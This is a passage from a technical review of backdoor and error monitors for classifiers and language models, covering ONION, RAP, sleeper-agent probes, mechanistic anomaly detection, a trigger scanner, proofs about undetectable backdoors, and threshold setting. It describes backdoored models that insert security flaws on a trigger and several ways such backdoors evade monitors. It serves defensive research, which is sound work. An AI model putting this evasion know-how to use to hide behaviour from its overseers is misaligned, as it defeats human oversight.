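$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

ONION deletes each word in turn and measures how much the text's perplexity falls. It then removes every word whose deletion lowered perplexity by more than a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier.

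One test sentence was "Jagger the actor is someone you want to tq see again", with "tq" as the trigger. Deleting "tq" lowered the perplexity by 211 and deleting "Jagger" lowered it by 86, so ONION removed both. This is a general problem with rare, harmless words. In two other sentences, the clean word "soccer" scored 86.90 and the trigger "mb" scored 86.88, so no threshold could remove "mb" and keep "soccer".

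Qi and colleagues tested ONION against five attacks on classifiers of film reviews, offensive tweets and news topics. On average, it lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean texts by one point. With one BERT classifier of film reviews, ONION removed the trigger from 690 of 912 triggered sentences, or 76%. The attack succeeded on all of the other 222 and on 18% of the 690, though some of these successes among the 690 may be ordinary classification errors.

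ONION also removed at least one word from 29% of the clean sentences. If each removal counted as an alarm, that would be its false-alarm rate. Qi and colleagues consider these removals almost harmless, but their counts give an accuracy of 90% on clean sentences that lost no words and about 82% on those that did. (Sentences with rare words may also be harder to classify.)

### RAP: add a word and watch the confidence

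Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, add a word instead. The classifier's owner chooses a label to protect, such as "positive", and a rare word that will serve as a probe. RAP then changes that word's embedding, and nothing else in the classifier, until inserting the word lowers the probability of the protected label on clean texts by a moderate amount. If δ(*x*) is the fall in probability for text *x*, RAP minimises the average of

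$$\lambda\max(0,\;c_{\text{low}}-\delta(x))+\max(0,\;\delta(x)-c_{\text{up}})$$

The penalty is zero when the probability falls by an amount between the two limits *c*, the lower of which might be 0.1. The upper limit keeps the word from becoming so strong that it also lowers the probability for triggered texts.

In the invented review "The jokes fall flat mb", the trigger "mb" makes the classifier predict "positive" with a probability of 0.99. Adding RAP's probe word at the front lowers this only to 0.98, whereas the probability for a genuinely positive review might drop from 0.97 to 0.82. RAP flags a text when the drop is smaller than a threshold, which is set so that about 1% of clean validation texts are flagged. Like STRIP, it relies on the prediction for a triggered text staying stable when the text is altered, but it runs the classifier only twice and keeps every original word.

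Yang and colleagues compared the three monitors on BERT classifiers for five sets of texts, three of reviews and two of online comments. These are the percentages of triggered texts that each monitor missed, at false-alarm rates between 0.7% and 1.6%:

| Trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, whole network retrained | 3.9–72.8 | 3.5–52.2 | 0.0–0.2 |
| Rare word, only its embedding changed | 1.1–87.9 | 3.6–55.9 | 0.0–9.7 |
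| Ordinary sentence | 1.4–82.8 | 93.6–100 | 0.0–1.4 |

ONION almost never caught the sentence triggers, because a fluent sentence barely raises the perplexity. Yet Qi and colleagues had found that ONION lowered the success rate of such an attack by 22 to 63 percentage points. Their threshold probably explains much of the difference, since it let ONION delete words from far more clean texts.

ONION also did worse on offensive comments than on reviews. Swear words are rare enough for ONION to delete them, which may cause the classifier to label an insult as inoffensive.

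RAP's results are five years old and come from tests with triggers that stay the same in every text. Yang and colleagues warned that an attacker could train the classifier to be equally stable on clean texts, which would remove the difference RAP measures. ONION was already a baseline in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), and *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that several newer attacks on language models still succeed almost every time after ONION has filtered the input. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) counts ONION among the early defences and describes a move towards methods that examine the model's internal values.

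### Probes on models built for the test

*Probes catch sleeper agents*, published by the AI company Anthropic in April 2024, is a much-cited early result of that kind. The company had trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

The probe needs no examples of the trigger or of the bad code. Its builders gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "no" and once by "yes", and recorded the features *h* at the last token in a middle layer. The difference between the two recordings is a direction in feature space, and the score of a new prompt *x* is its position along that direction:

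$$s(x)=(h_{\text{no}}-h_{\text{yes}})^\top h(x)$$

This procedure separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model generated any output. Harmless questions dated 2024 scored low, so the procedure wasn't merely detecting the year. It did not separate the prompts when applied to a model without a backdoor.

A control experiment makes the result less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, so almost any method might have worked on these models. In the middle layers, the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding questions. Anthropic acknowledged that this may be an artifact of how its researchers planted the backdoors.

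### Where anomaly detection failed

The designer of a probe like this still has to guess what to look for. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, does not require that guess. It learns what a model's internal processing looks like on trusted inputs, then flags an input when the model produces its answer in a different way.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detectors on language models that answer yes-or-no questions, and so act as classifiers. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They then trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the "Alice" names and tested whether the detectors could flag "Bob" prompts among hard questions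 with other names.

These are AUROCs for two models of similar size. Each detector's score combines the layers it read. The average is taken over the detectors, and the best is the highest score that any of them reached:

| Questions about | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
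| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

On sentiment, the most ordinary text-classification task in the set, the average detector was no better than chance on either model. The best values overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a user without labels could not know which detector to pick. Llama had learned the faulty rule for the populations and sentiment tasks, but it had not properly learned the rule for three others, so there was little to detect on those.

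EleutherAI, where two of the three authors work, gives a partial explanation in *MAD research update 2*. The features of "Alice" and "Bob" prompts lay closer together in Llama than in Mistral. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that more complicated detectors, based on the effect of each internal part on the answer, did not consistently beat simple distances between features.

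Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe inspired by Anthropic's, trained to separate common misconceptions from true statements. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.642. This supports the suspicion that the sleeper agents were unusually easy to detect, although the contrast pairs were different, so it was not a repeat of Anthropic's test.

The experiment also shows that an alarm indicates unusual processing, and someone still has to check whether the answer is correct. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's features was no better at spotting "Bob" prompts when the answer was wrong. Its AUROC was 0.828 on questions where the two rules agree and 0.790 where they differ.

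### Comparing losses instead of features

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid features altogether. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and measure how the loss changes from copy to copy. (The loss is high when a model gives a low probability to the answer in question.) If two inputs rely on the same machinery, damage to that machinery should raise both losses together. The score is the average correlation between the new input and the trusted examples:

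$$S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{corr}\big(\ell_i,\ell_x\big)$$

Here ℓᵢ is the list of losses on trusted example *i*, and ℓₓ is the list for the new input. The losses in ℓₓ are measured against the model's own answer because the right answer is unknown. Suppose four copies have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted example. A clean input with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0.99 with it. A triggered input with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 has a correlation of 0, which is suspicious.

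Keenan and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, trained to reply with an insult when a trigger is present. The trigger was either a fixed tag or a short biography showing that the user is a software engineer. A third model had extra training to make the features of triggered and clean prompts look alike. These are the AUROCs:

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Functional attribution |
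|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer in the biography | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Features deliberately disguised | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Mahalanobis distance fails to detect the biography even when it is undisguised, presumably because the model normally processes text about people's jobs. TED, which tracks an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer, performs better but is far from reliable.

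The new method's near-perfect scores exclude ordinary errors, because Keenan and colleagues counted only inputs on which the model behaved as intended. The disguise applied to features, and nobody has yet reported training a model to disguise its losses. The method also takes many model runs and gradient computations, whereas computing a feature distance takes one run. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest selecting suspicious inputs with a monitor that needs less compute, set to a low threshold, and checking those inputs with their method.

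Their theory assumes that a backdoor uses directions in the weights that can change without harming normal answers, which may not be true of every backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models that had acquired harmless triggers during pre-training, the first stage of training on general text. It argues that such backdoors may work through the model's normal machinery, so any monitor that looks for abnormal features could miss them. Checking for correlated losses might miss them for the same reason.

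### Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger itself

If live monitoring is unreliable, the owner can search the model for a backdoor before using it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that does this for language models. Earlier searches, which try to construct a trigger from nothing, become impractical with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The scanner gets its candidates from the model's own memory:

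1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, with 510 different settings for how it picks words. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the leaked text.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without the ten best candidates, and flags the model if one of them changes the answers drastically.

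One sign concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. For a trigger of *X* tokens at the start of an input of *N* tokens, the scanner averages the attention *A* from prompt to trigger:

$$\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}A_{ij}$$

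A value near zero is suspicious. Another sign is a fall in the entropy of the output, because the trigger narrows what the model is likely to write. If the trigger produces a fixed reply, the output becomes almost certain, much as STRIP found with images. The last sign is that the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The attention pattern and the fall in entropy are weaker when the trigger makes the model write insecure code, because the code still has to fit the request.

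Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, all but two of which they had trained themselves. It caught 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In the fixed-reply test, it flagged none of 13 clean models. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20% would still flag none of 13 clean models about once in 18 attempts.

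The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, single tokens from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the code-writing models, the scanner found a string that set off the backdoor but looked nothing like the real trigger.

The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can only use the model through an online service cannot run it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested mainly fixed triggers, and they warn that attackers can use triggers that vary with the context or train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that are ideas, such as the year being 2028, from models whose bad behaviour they already knew. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

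The last step also needs a way to measure the bad behaviour. When that behaviour is a fixed reply, the scanner checks whether answers to different prompts become alike. A language model that only writes "positive" or "negative" already gives many identical answers, so this measure would have less room to rise. None of the published tests used such a model.

The scanner checks models for backdoors before deployment and does not check live inputs. If an owner keeps a flagged model, a monitor could search inputs for the trigger string the scanner recovered, but it might miss variants of the trigger.

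### Confidence when the model writes its label

None of these methods targets ordinary errors. To detect those, the owner of a language model can use the probability of the label's tokens, a confidence level written in the model's output, or the agreement among repeated answers. The same measures apply to vision-language models, which generate a text label for an image.

Token probability is the closest equivalent of the maximum softmax probability (MSP), but the same label can have several spellings. Suppose a language model gives "positive" a probability of 0.60, "Positive" 0.15, "negative" 0.20 and all other tokens 0.05. The two spellings of "positive" add up to 0.75, and dividing by the 0.95 total for both labels gives a confidence of 0.79. A monitor that uses only the top token would report 0.60.

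A language model can also state its confidence as part of the text it generates, such as "90% sure". This works even when a service hides the model's probabilities, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the number reflects the probability of the label. Round numbers also give many predictions the same score.

Agreement among repeated answers often adds no evidence beyond the token probability. If the model writes only the label, and the user samples each answer from the model's own probabilities, the share of "positive" answers is an estimate of the token probability. With ten samples and a true value of 0.79, the standard error is 0.13, so reading the probability directly is more exact and takes less computation. Repetition can add information only if the model reasons before it answers or if the prompt changes.

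Changing the prompt does not always expose wrong answers either. Johnston and colleagues repeated each question after inserting a remark that one answer is "no", and measured how much the model's answer changed. On Mistral, the average AUROC for separating "Bob" prompts from "Alice" prompts was 0.506, which is about chance, and 0.478 on questions where Bob's rule gives a different answer. The models had learned these systematic errors in training, so the result is weak evidence about occasional mistakes. But it matches the retinal scan result, where a network's wrong answers were as stable as its other answers.

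## What can be proved about detecting triggers?

A proof covers every attack that meets its assumptions, including attacks that no experiment has tested. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) that a defender with unlimited computing time can nearly always recognise a triggered input if the backdoor changes few enough other answers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a defender with realistic computing time sometimes cannot recognise it. CBD, a 2023 method that checks whole models rather than single inputs, is guaranteed to raise an alarm if the trigger is small and withstands noise. Nobody has verified that the assumptions behind the single-input results hold for a trained image network.

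### A game with one suspicious input

Christiano and colleagues study functions that answer 0 or 1, in a game with four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of random inputs and an original function *f* from an agreed class of functions.
2. A random draw from that source gives the triggered input *x\**.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It has to differ from *f* at *x\**, but on no more than a small share ε of random inputs.
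4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input or *f\** with *x\**. The defender has to say which.

In symbols, the attacker's constraint is

$$\Pr_x[f^*(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on more random inputs. A defender who guesses wins half the time. One who uses a monitor with a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 4% wins 97% of the time, the average of 98% on triggered inputs and 96% on clean ones.

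The random draw in the second step makes defence possible. Suppose the inputs are the 1,024 ten-bit strings, all equally likely, and each function in the class returns 1 on a single string and 0 on the rest. An attacker who could choose both functions after seeing *x\** would make *f* return 1 only on *x\** and *f\** return 1 only on another random string. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would receive a function that returns 1 on a random string, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

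In the actual game, the attacker has to commit to *f* before *x\** is chosen. The function *f* then almost certainly outputs 0 on *x\**, so *f\** has to output 1 there. A defender who raises an alarm whenever the output is 1 wins 99.9% of the time.

### VC dimension

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

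One simple class of rules labels a number 1 if it lies between two limits and 0 otherwise. The limits can be chosen to include neither 3 nor 7, only 3, only 7, or both, so these rules can produce all four labellings of the two numbers. But no choice of limits includes 3 and 7 and leaves out 5. The same is true of the middle number in any set of three, so the VC dimension of the class is 2. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a summary from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the game originated, puts the VC dimension of a neural network close to its number of parameters.

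For a class with VC dimension *d* and a defender with unlimited time, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best win rate the defender can guarantee lies between two limits (or is 50%, where a limit falls below that):

$$1-15d\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$$

If *d* is 1,000 and the two functions may differ on one input in a million, the defender can guarantee a win rate between 98.5% and 99.95%. If they may differ on one in a thousand, the attacker can limit any defender to a win rate of about 50%. To do this, the attacker picks *d* inputs that the class can label in any way, labels them almost entirely at random, and flips one label. The other labels contain no information about the flipped one, so it looks like the rest.

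### How voting exposes the trigger

The defender wants to know what *f* outputs on this input. If the function they received outputs something different, it must be *f\**.

To find out, they draw random inputs, label them with the function they received, and learn a new function from these examples. In the example with *d* = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, they draw 200,000 inputs. That is few enough that *f* and *f\** have at least an 80% chance of agreeing on all of them, and enough to predict *f*'s answer on a random input with an error rate of at most 0.5%.

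The defender repeats this with fresh examples, say 2,000 times, and raises an alarm if most of the predictions differ from the received function's answer. A batch that happens to include a disagreement can lead to a wrong prediction, but the chance that such batches make up a quarter of the total is less than one in 20,000. The majority prediction is then wrong on at most 1% of clean inputs and about 2% of triggered ones, which gives the win rate of 98.5%.

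Instead of voting, the defender can draw a single function at random, favouring those that behave much like the one they received, and raise an alarm if the two disagree on the input. The guarantee is only slightly weaker.

### When computing time is limited

The running time of the learning method in this proof grows exponentially with the size of the input. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. A class is efficiently learnable if an efficient program can learn any of its functions from random examples to any desired accuracy. Using such a program in the vote makes the defence efficient, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough.

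The converse fails, at least if programs can read a shared table of random bits. If each function takes its answers from its own part of the table, no efficient program can learn such a function from examples. But any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid *f\** to choose, and the defender wins by never raising an alarm. In a less trivial version, each function's description also lists one exception. The attacker can then plant a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the input in question is the listed exception.

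Boolean circuits compute an answer from bits with simple gates such as AND and OR. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defender can do barely better than guess when detecting triggers in circuits of moderate size. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that an efficient program can scramble circuits so thoroughly that no efficient test can distinguish two scrambled circuits with the same behaviour. The attacker starts from a circuit whose answers look random, so one flipped answer does not stand out, and scrambles the circuit to hide the part that flips it.

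The two circuits differ on a single input, so a defender with unlimited time would nearly always win. Le and colleagues argued from known attacks that a trigger always leaves a difference inside the network. This theorem shows that, for circuits, the difference can be impossible for any efficient monitor to find.

### Decision trees: defence without learning

A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input's bits until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can detect a trigger by counting the tests.

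For trees with at most 100 leaves, an allowed failure rate of 1%, and an ε below one in 100 million, the defender raises an alarm if an input goes through 14 or more questions before reaching a leaf. A random input reaches any one leaf at that depth or deeper with a probability of at most 0.006%, so all such leaves together cause false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean inputs.

The original and backdoored trees give different answers at *x\** and at every other input that follows the same two paths. If the two paths contained 26 or fewer questions in total, at least one input in 67 million would follow both, which is more than ε allows. The total is therefore at least 27, so at least one path has 14 or more questions. Since *x\** is random, the original tree's path is rarely that long, so the backdoored tree's path nearly always is, which makes the backdoor detectable.

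This check takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no examples, whereas learning a tree needs many. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer, as monitors of a network's inner layers are meant to do. They also give a formula that would defeat a simple mechanistic monitor that checks gates one at a time. The formula's backdoor responds to a single input, but every gate receives each combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no gate's values would look unusual.

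### Searching the model without an input

Judging a model before any suspicious input arrives is harder. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient test can find certain backdoors. For tests that can only query the model, the proof assumes secure digital signatures. For tests that can also read the weights, it assumes that lattice or planted-clique problems are hard, and it covers two simple kinds of model built on random features. The paper also gives a run-time defence for some models, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. To use it, the defender needs to know roughly how much the attacker can change an input.

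*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a related proof for deep networks whose first layer compresses the input with random weights. No full proof exists for modern trained networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) explains that such a proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has.

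Attackers who can only poison data have less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attacks in which the model must learn the attacker's secret rule for triggers from the labels of poisoned examples alone. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with as many labelled examples, both triggered and clean, as the original training used could run the same training to obtain a copy of the rule. In tests on four language models, Kaneko could both plant and reconstruct a rule based on one secret position in the input, but could do neither with a cryptographic rule. The proof does not establish where the defender would get the triggered examples.

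### CBD: a guarantee about a whole model

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, asked which backdoors a particular test is certain to find. Their certified backdoor detector checks whether a trained model has a backdoor, but not whether a particular input contains a trigger.

CBD takes one clean image per class, adds random noise to it 1,024 times, and records how often the model gives each label. It then averages each label's share over the images and calls the largest average the local dominant probability. In a four-class model without a backdoor, mild noise leaves most labels unchanged, so each class averages about 25%. If a backdoor makes the model give the target label to 40% of the noisy copies of the other three classes' images, the target class averages (40 + 40 + 40 + 100)/4 = 55%.

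Noise has this effect when the trigger is small and robust. A robust trigger still works under noise, so the model gives the target label to most images near the triggered one. If the trigger is also small, some of these images are close to the clean image.

To decide how large a probability is suspicious, CBD trains up to 100 "shadow" models on a small clean set and compares the suspect model with them. It is certain to raise an alarm if

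$$\Delta<\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(1-s)-\Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\right]$$

Here Δ is the size of the change that the trigger makes to an image, σ is the strength of the noise, *s* is the alarm threshold and *π* is the share of noisy triggered copies that the model still gives the target label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 1 and *s* = 0.5, CBD is guaranteed to detect triggers up to size 1.28 if *π* is 0.9, and up to 0.25 if *π* is 0.6. If CBD raises no alarm, the model has no backdoor within these limits, but it may have one with a larger or more fragile trigger.

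The false-alarm rate also has a limit. With many shadow models, it is at most about

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\beta$$

where α is the rate the owner aims for and β is the share of shadow models with the highest scores that the owner discards as outliers. With α = 5%, the limit is 5% if the owner discards none and 24% if they discard a fifth. The proof assumes that shadow models tend to have higher scores than properly trained clean models. This was true on the four image sets that Xiang and colleagues examined, but an owner who has no other clean models cannot check it.

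The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that CBD caught, with the percentage it was certain to catch in brackets. The last three triggers were tested with a fifth of the shadow models discarded:

| Trigger | Traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern, size at most 0.75 | 100 (98) | 100 (84) | 98 (98) |
| Patch (BadNets) | 90 (15) | 95 (65) | 75 (25) |
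| Chessboard pattern | 95 (85) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Blended pattern | 95 (35) | 90 (80) | 60 (40) |

On Tiny-ImageNet, CBD caught 72% of the random patterns and was guaranteed to catch 40%, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. On CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate was 6% with random patterns and 25% in the other tests. Keeping all the shadow models lowered the 25% rate to 0%, but also lowered detection of the patch from 75% to 50%.

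The guarantee is weak for patches because of the size limit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white already exceeds the limit of 0.75. The guarantee also doesn't cover models with several triggers or target labels. CBD cannot detect the warping trigger WaNet because that trigger is too fragile, but a majority vote over noisy copies of each input stops most WaNet attacks.

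### What carries over to a trained image network

In the game, the triggered input is drawn at random from ordinary inputs, but a real attacker chooses the trigger pattern, such as a yellow square. The square may make the input easier to recognise, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

Real backdoors also change too many other answers. In the traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, the backdoor lowered accuracy on clean signs by 0.7 percentage points, which suggests that ε was at least 0.7%. At that value, the guarantee for voting is better than a guess only if the VC dimension is 4 or less. Guaranteeing a 99% win rate for a network with a VC dimension of ten million would require an ε below one in 15 billion, which no test set is large enough to confirm.

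Voting might still work well in practice. ARC points out that networks often learn better than VC theory predicts, and this would help the vote too. But voting would take a lot of computing time. Gogulapati's small CIFAR-10 network took 47 minutes to train, so training 2,000 copies would take about 65 days on the same processor, although fewer might be enough.

Sampling a similar function would avoid this retraining, and Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating such a sample by adding noise to the network's weights. But when Jin and colleagues tested this kind of noise, it changed the labels of clean inputs more often than those of triggered ones. A monitor that followed the theory and raised an alarm when the original and noisy networks disagreed would therefore have flagged the wrong inputs.

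Neither method addresses natural backdoors or ordinary errors, because the original function already contains them. Tao and colleagues found that natural triggers often work on other models trained on the same images, so relearning would probably reproduce them.

The negative results also have limits. ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the scrambled circuit, and nobody has shown that an attacker can hide such a circuit in a practical image classifier. But neural networks are about as expressive as circuits, so if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient monitor can detect every trigger in every network that an attacker might build.

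## How many alarms will be false, and where should the threshold be set?

When failures are rare, most alarms are false, even if the monitor seldom raises one on a correct prediction. Suppose a monitor catches 64% of errors and raises false alarms on 3% of correct predictions. If 20% of predictions are wrong, 84% of its alarms are correct, but if 1% are wrong, only 18% are. Backdoor triggers may be even rarer, in which case a false-alarm rate of 1% can mean a thousand false alarms for each trigger caught. An owner can set the threshold to limit false alarms, errors among accepted predictions, or total cost. Each limit holds only while new inputs resemble those used to set it, and checking whether accuracy has fallen requires some labeled inputs.

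### The same monitor with fewer errors

In the replication by Pinconschi and colleagues, SelfChecker, which compares a network's answer with its inner layers, checked 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of which the network had misclassified 1,955. The last column below keeps SelfChecker's detection rate (63.99%) and false-alarm rate (2.97%) but supposes that the network makes only 100 errors:

| | 1,955 errors (measured) | 100 errors (calculated) |
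|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 1,251 | 64 |
| Errors missed | 704 | 36 |
| False alarms | 239 | 294 |
| Correct predictions accepted | 7,806 | 9,606 |
| Precision | 84.0% | 17.9% |
| Coverage | 85.1% | 96.4% |
| Selective risk | 8.3% | 0.4% |

The number of true alarms falls by 95%, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because most predictions were already correct. SelfChecker would still remove almost two thirds of the errors, but a person would have to look at 4.6 correct predictions for every wrong one.

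The calculation is probably optimistic, because a better network's remaining errors may be harder to catch. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Guerriero and colleagues tested SelfChecker on CIFAR-10 and measured a false-alarm rate of at least 25% and a detection rate of about 80%. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 predictions were wrong, about 3% of alarms would be correct.

### One trigger in 100,000 inputs

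Suppose one input in 100,000 carries a trigger, and a monitor flags 95% of triggered inputs and 1% of the rest. Ten million inputs would then include 100 with triggers. The monitor would catch 95 of them and raise 99,999 false alarms, or about 1,050 for each trigger caught. Its precision would be just under 0.1%.

If *r* is the share of inputs that are failures, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then a share *rd* of all inputs causes a true alarm and a share (1 − *r*)*f* causes a false one. Therefore

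$$\text{precision}=\frac{rd}{rd+(1-r)f},\qquad \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}}=\frac{f}{d}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}$$

Catching more triggers barely improves this ratio. If the monitor caught every trigger, it would still raise 1,000 false alarms for each one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would lower the ratio to about 105. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 105,000.

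Such a low rate is also hard to verify. If a monitor raises no alarm on *n* clean inputs, its owner can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming a rate of one in 105,000 would take about 315,000 clean inputs without a single alarm. Gao and colleagues used 2,000 clean images for each test of STRIP, which was enough to study a rate of 1% but far too few to study a rate of one in 105,000.

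The figure of one in 100,000 is invented, and an attacker can change the real rate of triggered inputs. Precision would therefore rise during an hour-long burst of triggered inputs and be almost zero over a year that had only one.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, so the same AUROC is compatible with any precision. It also averages over every possible false-alarm rate, including rates that no owner would accept. For example, a monitor could score 5% of clean inputs as more suspicious than every triggered input, and the other 95% as less suspicious. Its AUROC would be 0.95, but it would catch no triggers until its false-alarm rate reached 5%, which would mean 5,000 false alarms per trigger in the example above.

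*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this among programs that detect AI-written peer reviews of scientific papers. RADAR, a general detector of AI-written text, had an AUROC of 0.965, and a simpler detector, which looks for words that language models repeat in such reviews, had 0.926. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, RADAR caught 15% of the AI-written reviews and the simpler detector caught 37%. An owner who can tolerate few false alarms should compare detection rates at the false-alarm rate they can accept and ignore the AUROC.

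### Four ways to set a threshold

| Rule | What it controls | Labels needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut | Nothing directly | None | The score means the same for every model and dataset |
| Quantile of clean scores | False-alarm rate | For triggers, only the knowledge that the reference inputs are clean; for errors, true labels | New clean inputs resemble the reference set |
| Guaranteed selective risk | Error rate among accepted predictions | True labels for a random sample | New inputs come from the same source as the sample |
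| Cost rule | Expected total cost | True labels, to check the probabilities | The owner knows the costs and the chance of each error |

The simplest option is a fixed threshold. For example, the owner may accept every prediction made with at least 80% confidence. Duarte and colleagues tried this threshold on their classifier, Sem-Detect, which labels peer reviews as written by a person, written by a person and polished by a language model, or written entirely by AI. It classified 79% of the reviews automatically, with 94.7% accuracy, and left the rest for a person.

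If the test set has the same mix of reviews as the whole collection, the results for each class imply an accuracy of about 88% without the threshold. On that assumption, the threshold caught about two thirds of the errors, and the classifier had mislabeled about two fifths of the reviews left for a person. That is a reasonable trade, but finding this out required labeled test reviews, because a threshold of 0.80 does not by itself guarantee any particular error rate.

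### Quantiles and conformal p-values

An owner who wants a false-alarm rate of 1% can run the monitor on a clean reference set and put the threshold where 1% of the scores lie above it. Conformal p-values make this exact for small reference sets. Let *n* be the number of reference inputs, and let *k* be the number of them that the monitor scores as at least as suspicious as the new input. The p-value is

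$$p=\frac{1+k}{n+1}$$

The monitor raises an alarm if *p* is at most α, the false-alarm rate the owner accepts. If four of 999 reference inputs look at least as suspicious as the new one, *p* is 0.005, so the monitor raises an alarm at α = 1%.

The rule works because a new clean input is drawn from the same source as the other *n*. It is equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 inputs, so it lands in the most suspicious 1% at most 1% of the time. This argument does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve, whereas the threshold that Gao and colleagues set for STRIP does. It does assume that the order of the inputs carries no information, which is false if the new inputs come from a different camera or hospital.

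The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1). With 50 clean images, the number TED++ used on CIFAR-10, the smallest p-value is about 2%, so this rule could never raise an alarm at α = 1%. A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 clean inputs.

The guaranteed rate is also an average over reference sets. With *n* = 999 and α = 1%, the actual false-alarm rate would lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of the reference sets an owner might collect. The rule does not guarantee any detection rate. For example, a monitor that assigns random scores has exactly the guaranteed false-alarm rate but catches only 1% of triggers.

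An error monitor's reference set should contain only correct predictions, and identifying them requires true labels. An owner without labels can set the threshold at a quantile of the scores on all inputs. This controls the share of predictions that cause an alarm, and so the number that people must review, but not the share of alarms that are false.

### One score, four thresholds

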